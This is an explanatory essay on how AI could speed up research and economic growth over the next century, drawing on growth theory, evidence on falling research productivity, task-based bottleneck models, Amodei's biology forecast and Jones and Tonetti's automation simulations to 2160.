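# How AI could change scientific and technological progress over the next century

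## How new ideas become economic growth

Economists, forecasters and scientists have tried to estimate how much artificial intelligence (AI) could change the pace of discovery and invention, and how that would affect incomes and health over the next hundred years. Their answers range from a continuation of the growth rich countries have long had to an unprecedented acceleration. Most of this work starts from growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why average incomes rise over the long run. Growth theorists attribute the rise to new ideas, which include higher-yielding seeds, engines, vaccines, software and the layout of an assembly line. AI matters to them mainly because it might help people find such ideas, or find them on its own.

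Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) plotted it on a scale where steady percentage growth makes a straight line, and a straight line fits remarkably well, even through two world wars and the Great Depression. In *AI in Research & Development*, the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones (2026) estimates that income per person has grown 18- to 20-fold since 1870, while life expectancy has risen by about 35 years. His example of this progress is the trip from Illinois to California, which took five or six months by covered wagon and now takes less than five hours by jet, an improvement that adding more wagons could not have achieved.

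Economists separate growth that comes from more labour and capital, such as equipment, from growth that comes from using them better. The second kind is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. It is the usual measure of technological progress, though a rough one, because it also changes when people move into jobs that suit them better or worse. In US private business, total factor productivity grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 percent a year from 2003 to 2022.

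### Why an idea is not like a machine

Ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. Calculus and the design of a vaccine are examples. A computer is a rival good, because nobody else can use it while one person does. Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for work that put nonrivalry at the centre of growth theory.

The Asterisk essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* illustrates the point with a factory that makes 100 cars a day. To make 200, the owner can build a second factory with the same machines and number of workers, without redesigning the car or reinventing the assembly line. Doubling the physical inputs doubles output, so if the designs also improve, output more than doubles.

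Income per person depends on capital *per person* but on the *total* stock of ideas. A million workers need a million computers for each to gain what one worker gains from one computer, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program. In the simplest version of the model, output is Y = A·L, where L is the number of workers and A is the stock of ideas, so output per worker is A.

More people looking for ideas will find more of them. Since ideas cross borders, a country's growth depends on the number of researchers in all the countries that work at the frontier. Singapore's growth, for example, also draws on ideas from other countries.

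### The idea production function

How fast new ideas appear, given research effort and what people already know, is the subject of one equation, the idea production function:

dA/dt = c · S^λ · A^φ

- A is the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is the amount that research adds to it per unit of time.
- S is research effort, usually the number of researchers.
- c is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much in the same time. If it is below 1, some of them repeat each other's work.
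- φ (phi) captures how past discoveries affect the next one. When φ is positive, old ideas help researchers find new ones. When φ is negative, each discovery leaves fewer or harder ones behind. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, use the standard images for the two cases: standing on the shoulders of giants, and fishing out a pond.

What matters for living standards is the percentage growth of A. Call it g and divide both sides by A:

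g = (dA/dt)/A = c · S^λ · A^(φ−1)

Now suppose that research effort grows at a steady rate n, and ask when g can stay constant. The term S^λ grows at the rate λn. The term A^(φ−1) changes at the rate (φ−1)g, which is negative as long as φ is below 1. For g to hold still, the two must cancel: λn + (φ−1)g = 0. Rearranged, that is the long-run growth rate:

g = λn / (1−φ)

The size of the research workforce has dropped out of the formula, and so has c. Only the *growth* of research effort is left.

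*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2022) finds that US data roughly fit λ = 1 and φ = −2. With these values, if research effort grows by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 1 × 1% / (1 + 2), or about 0.33 percent a year. For long-run growth of 1 percent a year, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year indefinitely.

If an economy growing at 1 percent a year doubled its number of researchers overnight, and that number then kept growing at the old 3 percent, economic growth would jump to 2 percent. It would then fall back toward 1 percent, because the extra discoveries would make the next ones harder. By Charles Jones's calculation, it would be halfway back after about 14 years. A would still end up 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, times as high as it would otherwise have been. With ten times the researchers, it would end up about 2.15 times as high. The same arithmetic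 applies to artificial researchers. A fixed number of them, however large, would produce a temporary burst of growth and a lasting gain in income. Permanently faster growth would require a research workforce that itself grows faster, or a change in how research works.

### Research productivity has fallen

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues provided the best-known evidence on the value of φ. They tested an assumption built into many earlier growth models, that a constant number of researchers can keep productivity growing at a constant rate (φ = 1 in the notation above). To do this, they measured research productivity, the progress achieved per unit of research effort. For the whole US economy, they divided the growth of total factor productivity by the "effective number of researchers", meaning spending on research and other intellectual property divided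 by the pay of highly educated workers.

Bloom and colleagues reported in a 2017 working paper that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had, if anything, slowed. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. At that pace, it halves every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort over the same period just to keep growth steady.

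Research productivity fell in almost every area studied. Sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity halved every 7 to 11 years for corn yields, depending on the measure, and about every 20 years for new drugs. For cotton, it rose on one of the two measures.

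The chip case is the mildest of these, although it looks like the worst. Chip density grew 35 percent a year, so researchers made an enormous amount of progress for each step of added difficulty, and the implied φ is about 0.8. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies added researchers so quickly. The difference between 0.8 and −2 is a reason not to apply one field's numbers to the whole economy.

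#### Why it has fallen

The most common explanation for falling research productivity, known as "fishing out", is that people take the easy ideas first. The structure of DNA, for example, can be discovered only once. If this explanation is right, the decline would be permanent.

Another is what Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each newcomer has more to learn before reaching the frontier and can master a smaller share of it. In earlier work he showed that inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent and that research teams were growing. He quotes Einstein, who lamented in 1932 that the individual investigator was confined "to a smaller and smaller section" of knowledge. More recent evidence also suggests this. The further researchers and inventors move from their previous work, the less impact their papers and patents have, and that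 penalty was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

The average researcher may also have become less able. The share of the US labour force doing research has tripled since the 1960s, and if the ablest people were already researchers, the newcomers must on average be less able. Ekerdt and Wu estimated this effect from pay. People who left research for other graduate jobs had been earning less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that people at the margin of the profession are less able than its average member. In their model, average ability fell by about 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mostly because far more people went to college. In a 2026 appendix, they add that patents by inventors who started in the 2010s had fewer citations than patents by those who started in the 1980s, though they concede that the burden of knowledge could account for part of that.

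Researchers' average ability stops falling once research stops growing as a share of the workforce, so that part of the decline is temporary. Earlier estimates attributed the whole decline to φ. Correcting for this makes Ekerdt and Wu's predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high.

#### A dispute about what has become harder

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen. Firms that patented more still grew more, but the growth that firms achieved apart from their patents had declined. An Asterisk essay on an earlier version of the work reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen 50 percent since 1977. That estimate is too noisy to establish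 a rise, but it clearly shows no collapse. The number of breakthrough patents per research dollar had tripled, where a breakthrough is a patent whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The essay blames the slowdown in growth on markets in which better firms no longer win customers from worse ones.

The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises productivity by a given percentage, and they admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Patents are a more direct but incomplete count of inventions. Charles Jones points out that most firms never patent, and that over 70 percent of US corporate patents come from manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of the workforce. The evidence that growth per researcher has fallen therefore looks solid, but the cause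 is unclear. If markets already leave good inventions unused by failing to spread them, a larger supply of inventions from AI will raise incomes by less than the equation implies.

### The next century without AI

If long-run growth depends on growth in research effort, and researchers are people, then it ultimately depends on population growth. Yet Charles Jones roughly estimates that population growth contributed only 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth that the United States has averaged since the 1950s. The rising share of people who do research contributed 0.7 points, longer schooling 0.5, and a larger share of people in work 0.2. The remaining 0.3 came from a better match of people to jobs, much of it as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined.

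Every source of growth on that list except population growth has a limit. People cannot spend more than their whole lives in school, and a country cannot employ more than all its workers in research. Schooling has already almost stopped rising. Once the other sources run out, the formula gives growth of about 0.3 percent a year. Charles Jones acknowledges that they could last another 50 or even 100 years, so 0.3 percent is the model's long-run rate, not a forecast for any particular decade.

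Population growth may not last either. Holding a population steady takes slightly more than two children per woman. In United Nations figures from 2019, the fertility rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and in high-income countries as a group, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. The table shows how different paths of research effort affect productivity over a century, starting from productivity growth of 1 percent a year and using λ = 1 and φ = −2 as before.

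| Research effort | Productivity after 100 years (today = 1) | Growth rate in year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| grows 3% a year | 2.7 | 1.0% |
| grows 1% a year | 1.8 | 0.44% |
| stays constant | 1.6 | 0.25% |
| shrinks 1% a year | 1.4 | 0.13% |

With constant effort, productivity keeps rising forever, though more and more slowly, but with shrinking effort, as in the bottom row, it approaches a limit. Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, calls this the Empty Planet result. Fewer people each year work on harder problems, and the yearly additions to productivity shrink so fast that their total never exceeds a finite limit. For a population that falls by 1 percent a year, he calculates that income per person would level off about 60 to 90 percent above today's. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, the limit would be about 2.7 times today's income.

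The number of researchers could still grow considerably before that happens. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people do research. As China, India and other countries grow richer, that number could rise three- to sevenfold, which Charles Jones estimates could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth over a century. Women were less than 12 percent of US inventors in 2016, and he cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 points more. These gains are worth having, but they come from one-off increases in S, so their long-run effect would be the same as that of the overnight doubling above.

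### Two ways AI can enter

AI can enter this picture as a cheaper way to make goods and services, or as a researcher.

In a model by Joseph Zeira, the production of goods consists of many tasks, and machines do a fraction α of them, called the automation share. If productivity grows at the rate g, income per person grows at g/(1−α) in the long run, because higher output pays for more machines, which raise output again. With g at 1 percent, raising α from a third to a half lifts growth from 1.5 to 2 percent. But automating goods production only multiplies the growth that comes from discovery. If g is zero, long-run growth is also zero, unless machines do every task.

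Twentieth-century history is also evidence against the simple version. People automated a great deal of work, yet growth did not speed up, and for most of the century the share of income going to the owners of machines barely moved. People may have invented new tasks for themselves as fast as machines took over the old ones. Or the tasks left to people may have been bottlenecks, which limit total output because doing more of the other tasks cannot make up for them.

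AI that does research changes g itself, which is why Benjamin Jones thinks this could become AI's most important economic effect. Charles Jones applies the same task model to research. With λ = 1 and a population growing at n, the long-run growth rate becomes n/(1−φ−α), where α is now the automation share in research. At φ = −2 and n = 1 percent, automating half of research raises long-run growth only from 0.33 to 0.40 percent. At φ = 1/3, the growth rate would rise without limit once machines did two-thirds of the tasks. The data constrain φ too loosely for us to ignore this difference.

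AI may also address some proposed causes of falling research productivity better than others. Noah Smith argued in 2026 on his economics blog, Noahpinion, that AI removes the limit on the number of researchers, since more chips and data centres mean more of them. An AI system also does not need decades of training and can take in the literature of every field at once, which directly reduces the burden of knowledge. Smith accepts that some essential tasks may still need people, perhaps for a long time. None of the advantages he lists would replace the easy ideas that have already been found, so if this "fishing out" is the main reason for the decline, AI would add more and better researchers, but the remaining ideas would still be hard to find.

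Charles Jones cautions that major technologies such as electricity, engines and semiconductors did not raise growth above its 2 percent trend. Computers and laboratory instruments have also been automating parts of research for a century. Perhaps growth held steady because a new technology of that size arrived every few decades, and AI is the next in the series. AI's effect would still be large in that case, since growth may well slow without it.

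Small differences in the growth rate become large over a century because growth compounds. An income that grows at rate g ends the century (1+g)^100 times as high, which is about 7 times at 2 percent a year, 31 times at 3.5 percent, and 130 times at 5 percent. Raising growth from 2 to 2.5 percent would be hard to detect in a single year's statistics, but it increases the multiple from about 7 to nearly 12. At 0.3 percent, the long-run rate in Charles Jones's growth accounting, income rises by only about a third in a century. If AI only kept growth at 2 percent when it would otherwise have been 0.3 percent, people in a hundred years would be more than five times as rich as they would have been without it.

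## How much faster research goes when thinking becomes cheap

AI would affect long-run growth mainly by speeding up research, but research involves more than thinking. A biologist with a good idea still has to grow the cells, and a doctor still has to wait to see whether patients live longer. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) uses a model to quantify this limit. Given a fixed research budget and a goal, such as faster chips or longer survival with heart disease, the model calculates the rate of progress as AI improves.

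### Research as a set of tasks

In the model, research is a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code, running an experiment and analysing the results. People can do all of them. Machines can do some, and "machines" here means centrifuges, telescopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if a dollar spent on the machine gets more done than a dollar of wages. Three quantities then decide how much AI speeds up progress:

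- The automation share is the fraction of tasks that machines do.
- Machine productivity is how much machines get done at those tasks. The symbol k stands for the factor by which it improves.
- θ (theta) measures the strength of bottlenecks, or how far plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

θ works by setting the kind of average that turns the separate tasks into overall progress. If r is the amount of each task that gets done, progress is proportional to

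(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Suppose there are only two tasks, equally important, and people keep doing 1 unit of the first while a machine raises the second.

| θ | Kind of average | Second task at 100 | Second task at infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic | 50.5 | infinite |
| 0 | geometric | 10 | infinite |
| −1 | harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |

The arithmetic average is the ordinary one, and a huge number pulls it up. The geometric average of two numbers is the square root of their product. The harmonic average gives a driver's average speed over a route when each half of the distance is driven at a different speed. Someone who drives half the distance at 30 kilometres an hour cannot average more than 60, however fast they drive the other half, because the slow half alone takes as long as the whole route would at 60. When θ is near −1, research speed is roughly a harmonic average, so the tasks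 that go badly matter far more than the tasks that go well.

### What perfect machines would achieve

About two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes to labour. Jones therefore assigns the remaining third to machines, which overstates their share because much of that money pays for buildings and materials.

If machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, and θ is −1, research becomes 2.25 times as fast. Each task adds to the time research takes, as each stretch of road adds to the driver's time. When a laboratory divides its budget as well as it can, a task's share of that time equals its share of spending. Machine tasks account for a third of both, so eliminating the time they take makes research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also move the third of its budget that it spent on machine tasks to the human tasks, which speeds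 up research by another factor of 1.5. Better machines can then increase the speed further only by taking over new tasks.

The same reasoning covers every other case. If q is the share of today's spending that goes to tasks that perfect AI does not take over or improve, the highest possible gain is 1/q².

| What infinitely productive machines do | q | Highest gain in pace |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
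| All of today's machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| Those and 25% of today's human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| Those and 90% of today's human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

The first row more realistically describes AI that gets smarter without taking over human work, because better reasoning does not improve a microscope or a building.

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, because the industrial revolution raised growth roughly 10- to 20-fold. For a tenfold gain, 1/q² must be 10, so q, the budget share of the tasks people keep, must be 1/√10, or about 0.32. Human tasks now take 0.67 of the budget. Even with infinite intelligence, people can therefore keep at most 0.32/0.67 of their tasks, or 47 percent, and machines must take over at least 53 percent.

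Real machines will not be infinitely productive. If machines do half of all tasks at the start, and people keep a fraction h of the tasks they do now, the gain at θ = −1 is

1 / [ (2 − h)/(3√k) + 2h/3 ]²

If people keep 40 percent of their tasks, machines must become about 100 times as productive for research to go ten times as fast. If people keep 20 percent, machines need to be only about 10 times as productive, and if people keep none, about 4.4 times. Once machines do more than half the tasks, giving them more tasks is therefore a good substitute for making them more productive. Giving them more tasks also has limits. If machines took over every task but stayed as productive as they are now (h = 0, k = 1), research would go only 2.25 times as fast.

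These figures depend on some convenient assumptions. Researchers in the model are equally good at every task, so someone who used to write code can move to the laboratory bench. The model also assumes that the money saved can be used to hire more researchers at today's wages. If no more researchers were available, perfecting the present machines would speed up research by 1.5 times instead of 2.25.

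The figures also describe only the pace at the moment AI improves. If ideas get harder to find, part of the gain fades, as it would after a one-off increase in the number of researchers. Simulations of the whole economy show slower progress, because they combine progress across fields, and slow sectors again hold back fast ones.

Even a modest acceleration would matter if it lasted. The 1.44-fold gain from the table would lift productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year. Over 150 years, productivity would then rise nearly 50-fold instead of 15-fold. Jones calls AI of this kind "economically meaningful" and thinks it may be much more feasible than transformative AI.

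### How strong the bottlenecks are

The result depends heavily on θ being close to −1. The next table applies the same model to other values of θ, with one-third of spending again going to machines.

| θ | Highest gain from perfecting today's machine tasks | Human tasks machines must take over for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| −1/4 | 7.6 times | 5% |
| −1/2 | 3.4 times | 30% |
| −1 | 2.25 times | 53% |
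| −2 | 1.8 times | 68% |
| minus infinity (the scarcest task sets the pace) | 1.5 times | 85% |

The main estimate of θ comes from Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019), who studied teams of scientists and inventors. They gave each person an index of citation impact and looked for the kind of average that best predicted how often others would cite the team's joint work. The less-cited members predicted this better than the more-cited ones. Across hundreds of fields, θ was always negative, and its median was about −1, which corresponds to the harmonic average.

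This is good evidence about teams, but a weak colleague differs from a slow task because a team can give its hardest work to its best member. A famous scientist may also save minor projects for junior partners, in which case a modest result reflects the project rather than the partner. Jones and Ahmadpoor also found that people tend to work with others of similar impact. Every kind of average gives the same answer when all members are equal, so the estimate has to come from the less common mismatched teams. Finally, the differences between human researchers are small compared with a millionfold improvement in a machine's ability at something, so a θ estimated from citation data may not hold over that range. Jones acknowledges that the study varied people and not machines, but argues that the same principles apply.

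Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science, gives the same value for a different reason. If a program spends half its running time on one step, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. The overall speedup is a harmonic average of the speedups of the individual steps, because their times add up. The law fits research well when every project has to go through the same steps, and less well when a good idea makes a step unnecessary.

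Past improvements in research tools have not sped up understanding by the same factor. Jones points out that inverting the matrix for a single large regression, a routine calculation in economics, would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economists have not come to understand the economy millions of times faster. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye by a similarly vast factor, and astronomers still struggle to explain dark matter.

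These examples rule out the arithmetic average, but they are less useful for distinguishing −1 from a value just below zero. Suppose calculation was 5 percent of an economist's tasks and became a billion times faster. Research would become 50 million times as productive under the arithmetic average, 2.8 times under the geometric average, and about 1.05 times under the harmonic average. Nobody can measure the pace of economics well enough to tell the last two apart, and Jones conceded in his 2026 talk that it is hard to know what the measure would be. Falling research productivity complicates the comparison further, since better tools may have sped up research while the questions got harder.

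The evidence supports bottlenecks of some strength, and −1 is a reasonable central guess, but we still don't know whether a tenfold gain requires machines to take over 30 percent of human tasks or 68 percent. To help find out, Jones proposes splitting a research project into tasks, varying how well each one is done, and measuring the effect on the result. PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, provides part of the groundwork because it divides the work into 8,316 steps that examiners can grade separately. Ordinary test scores are a poor guide here because they are arithmetic averages, and a rocket with 98 percent of its parts would score very well on average but would not fly.

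### Where in the research process AI helps

The other large unknown is which tasks AI can take over, and this varies by field. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) divides research into four stages: finding a question, forming an idea that might answer it, designing something specific to try, and testing it. The table combines the paper's account of mathematics with the examples of drugs and computer chips from Oettl's talk *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026).

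| Stage | Drug development | Chip design | Pure mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which protein is malfunctioning? | What must the chip do, and how fast? | Which unproven statement is worth proving? |
| Idea | Which mechanism could treat the disease? | Which overall architecture? | What approach might prove it? |
| Design | Which of about 10^60 possible molecules? | Where do billions of transistors go? | How does the proof fit together? |
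| Testing | Clinical trials, over 10 years and about $2 billion per drug | Manufacturing and reliability tests | Checking the proof |

Agrawal and colleagues argue that AI has so far helped most with design. They draw on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who says a problem suits AI when it meets three conditions: too many combinations to try them all, a clear measure of success, and plenty of real or simulated data. Predicting the shapes of proteins, which DeepMind's AlphaFold does, met all three. Finding a good question or a new explanation also involves searching among countless combinations, but often with little data to learn from, and Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgment to remain essential to these tasks over roughly the next ten years. Their model assumes this, and they support the assumption with examples and arguments from the philosophy of science, but they have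 not measured the returns to AI at each stage of research.

When AI speeds up one stage of research, work piles up at the next. In chip design, AI has cut the time needed to lay out circuits from months to hours, according to Oettl, but companies still have to choose the architecture and manufacture the chip. In biology, a 2024 study by Cavalli, cited by Agrawal and colleagues, found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared, because someone had to check and interpret the predictions.

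Pure mathematics has the fewest obstacles of this kind. It needs almost no equipment, and a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean. If nearly all spending goes on people, the largest possible speedup is 1/h², where h is the share of tasks left to people. Perfect AI that left mathematicians 10 percent of their present tasks could make the field up to 100 times as fast, and at 1 percent the limit would be 10,000 times. The remaining tasks would probably include deciding which problems matter and whether a result is worth having. No one knows whether people could make such judgments 10 or 100 times as often as they do now, so the model probably sets no useful upper limit for mathematics. Software is similar, because programmers can test most of what they write on a computer.

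Drug development is the opposite case. Suppose laboratory experiments and clinical trials take 60 percent of the money and AI makes everything else free and instantaneous. With q at 0.6, the largest possible gain is 2.8 times. If experiments and trials take 80 percent, it is about 1.6 times. These percentages are illustrative, but this kind of limit is why Jones expects that even superintelligent AI might speed up such a field only modestly.

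The two models differ in one important way. Agrawal and colleagues multiply the productivities of the four stages, so a tenfold improvement in design makes research as a whole ten times as productive, even if testing stays the same. This is because they measure design by the chance that a tested candidate works. If one candidate in ten works today, perfect predictions would yield ten times as many successes from the same number of tests. That is the largest possible gain, because the chance cannot exceed 100 percent.

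In Jones's model, better thinking can replace only a little testing. How accurate that is depends on how much testing goes to candidates that a smarter researcher would have rejected. In drug development that could be a great deal, so the example's ceiling of 2.8 may be too low.

### A century of biology in a decade

The best-known forecast of a much larger gain is in Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic and trained as a biologist. He imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs in millions of copies, and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicted that such AI would give biology and medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Agrawal and colleagues note that company leaders have reason to sound optimistic, since it helps them raise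 money. Readers can still judge the essay's argument on its merits.

It begins with a question that Jones's model also tries to answer. Economists use "marginal returns to labour" for what one more worker adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei proposed that people should think about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and listed five things that limit them:

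- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so that even enormous computing power predicts them only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people slow many things down.
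- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

In Jones's model, if machines get 1 percent more productive, research speeds up by 1 percent times the machine share of spending, or about a third of a percent. The gain from each further 1 percent shrinks as the machines improve.

To get from such a list to a tenfold gain, Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Since most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, many researchers could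 pursue them at once.

This is a good argument that more intelligence would produce more *ideas* for tools, but it applies less to the work that turns a tool into a treatment. By Jones's arithmetic, a tenfold gain at θ = −1 requires AI to take over more than half of what human researchers now do. Amodei in effect accepts that condition, since his AI is a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything biologists do, including running experiments by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do. But if a technician still has to handle the samples, that task has not been automated. The forecast therefore depends on either capable robots or hands-on work being only a small part of research.

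Over a longer period, the list of tasks itself may change, which a model with a fixed set of tasks leaves out. Amodei expects AI to find ways around the obstacles, for example by developing tests on cells that replace experiments on animals. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of his essay doubted that anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks are unavoidable. That is a fair objection to treating 2.25 or 4 as permanent limits, but it does not show how long the workarounds would take, and a forecast of 5 to 10 years depends on that.

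Clinical trials are the hardest test of the forecast. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. He points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, and thinks a very effective drug could take about a year from start to finish. The vaccines are a favourable example, though, because the infection was spreading so fast that the trials could show a benefit within months. A drug that prevents a slowly developing disease needs years of observation even if it works perfectly.

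Waiting times also matter, but Jones's model misses them because it measures progress per dollar. A company with enough money can run 100 ten-year trials at once, but it still waits ten years for the first result. Amodei similarly expects a tenfold gain rather than a hundredfold one because, although many projects can run in parallel, each needs some minimum number of experiments done one after another. He finds 1,000 years of progress in a decade conceivable but is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year. Ageing takes decades to show its effects, so he hopes for reliable biological markers that would show early whether a drug against it works. Without them, he admits, people could double the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year timeframe and not yet know it.

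## Growth to 2160 if some tasks stay with people

A whole economy has bottlenecks, just as a laboratory does. A hospital with perfect software still needs nurses. To estimate how far the tasks that still need people will hold back growth, Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, measured what automation has done for the US economy since 1950, then ran a model based on those measurements forward to 2160. In the model, growth speeds up, but so slowly that output in 2040 is only about 4 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. They call their numbers preliminary, and there are some important differences between the figures in a January draft, a March revision and a talk Jones gave in May.

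### What automation has contributed so far

Jones and Tonetti's model works like Benjamin Jones's model of research, except that the tasks make up the whole economy. Economists usually describe the strength of the bottlenecks by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), where θ = (σ − 1)/σ. The January draft sets σ at 0.5, which gives the harmonic average (θ = −1). The March revision sets it at 0.3, so θ is about −2.3 and the bottlenecks are considerably stronger.

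Growth in total factor productivity then has two parts:

growth in total factor productivity = b + s · m

- b is how fast people get better at their own tasks, plus all other sources of growth apart from machines.
- s is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital.
- m is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people improve at theirs.

For US private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate b at −0.1 percent a year, s at 0.35 and m at 3.6 percentage points. Together these roughly account for the actual productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year, so nearly all of it came from machines. The estimate for people's own improvement, b, is low partly because it leaves out the gains from longer schooling, which government statisticians count separately. To take Jones and Tonetti's example, a graduate without a computer would probably not be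 much better at inverting a matrix or writing an essay today than in 1950.

Automating a task does not immediately raise productivity. Firms switch when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself leaves the cost of the task unchanged. The gain comes afterwards, because productivity at the task then grows at the machine's faster rate. With a gap of 3.6 percentage points a year between the two growth rates, the machine's productivity relative to a worker's doubles in about 20 years.

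Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but their existing machines had kept improving as they actually did. At least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. As the same machines keep improving, their tasks become so cheap that they make up little of total cost, and growth then depends mostly on the tasks people still do. In agriculture, where machines already did almost half of the tasks in 1950, the loss would have been only 28 percent.

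The weak point is the measurement of automation, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half as high, the lowest value of m that fits the data falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and machines might have contributed very little. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms automate expensive human tasks first. This is plausible, since machines tend to be good at tasks that people find hard, but nobody has yet tested it on these data.

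### What unlimited software would add

Suppose AI made software free and unlimited tomorrow. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output. If s now stands for the share of output that becomes unlimited, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the result is 1/0.98, or about 1.02, so unlimited software would make the country about 2 percent richer. For the driver in the last section, software is like a stretch of road that takes up 2 percent of the journey time, which is the most the driver can save.

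Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to all work a person could do remotely with a computer, which they assume earns half of all labour income, or a third of output.

| What becomes unlimited | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (33% of output) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The choice of σ therefore matters little for software but enormously for cognitive work. The best evidence that σ is below 1 comes from computers. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. This rules out a σ above 1 but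 doesn't show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.5. To narrow the range, Jones and Tonetti rely on published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which run from 0.3 to 0.7 and are upper limits for σ in their model.

The 19 percent figure is also based on displaced workers staying idle. If everyone who does cognitive work moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 percent. Few programmers would make equally good electricians, so the actual gain probably lies between the two figures. The formula also omits the effect of unlimited software or reasoning on research, which is why Jones and Tonetti use it only as a preliminary exercise.

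### Three paths to 2160

In the full simulation, ideas and automation reinforce each other. More output funds more research, which produces ideas that improve machines, and the machines then take over more tasks in factories and laboratories. Ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated (φ = −2).

The very long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks, and Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities. With full automation, machines eventually do every task. With incomplete automation, about 3 percent of tasks stay with people forever. In the baseline, the human share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. Their examples of tasks people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

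Until about 2100 the three paths are almost identical. These are the figures from the January draft:

| Year | Growth in income per person | Income compared with steady 1.4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.4% | the same |
| 2040 | 1.8% | 1.04 times |
| 2060 | 2.4% | 1.19 times |
| 2080 | 3.1% | 1.55 times |
| 2100 | 4.3% | 2.45 times |

After that, the three scenarios diverge. By the last point marked on the income chart, apparently 2140, income is 7.8 times the old trend with incomplete automation, 13.6 times in the baseline and 52.1 times with full automation. With full automation, growth then passes 25 percent a year and all income goes to the owners of machines. With incomplete automation, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve at their own tasks, and nearly all income goes to workers because what machines make has become almost free.

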